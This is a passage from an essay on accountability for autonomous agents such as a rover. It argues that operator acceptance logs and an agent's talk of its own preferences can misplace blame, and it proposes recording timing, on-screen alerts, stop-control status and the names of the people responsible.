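Explanations can also shift blame onto the operator. After an accident, a company might present a log of acceptances as proof that the operator had approved of what the rover was doing, even though accepting a statement in the protocol means only that it matches one's own version of events. The log should also record when each explanation appeared, how long the operator had to respond, what other alerts were on the screen and whether the stop control was working. An explanation that appeared two seconds before a collision is not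 evidence that the operator could have prevented the collision.

Explanations may also shift blame from people to the agent. An agent that talks about its beliefs and preferences can sound as if it chose freely, even though a developer wrote the plan and a manager approved its priority. A builder can store those people's names with each plan and priority, so that an investigator who keeps asking "why?" reaches someone who can answer for the decision.
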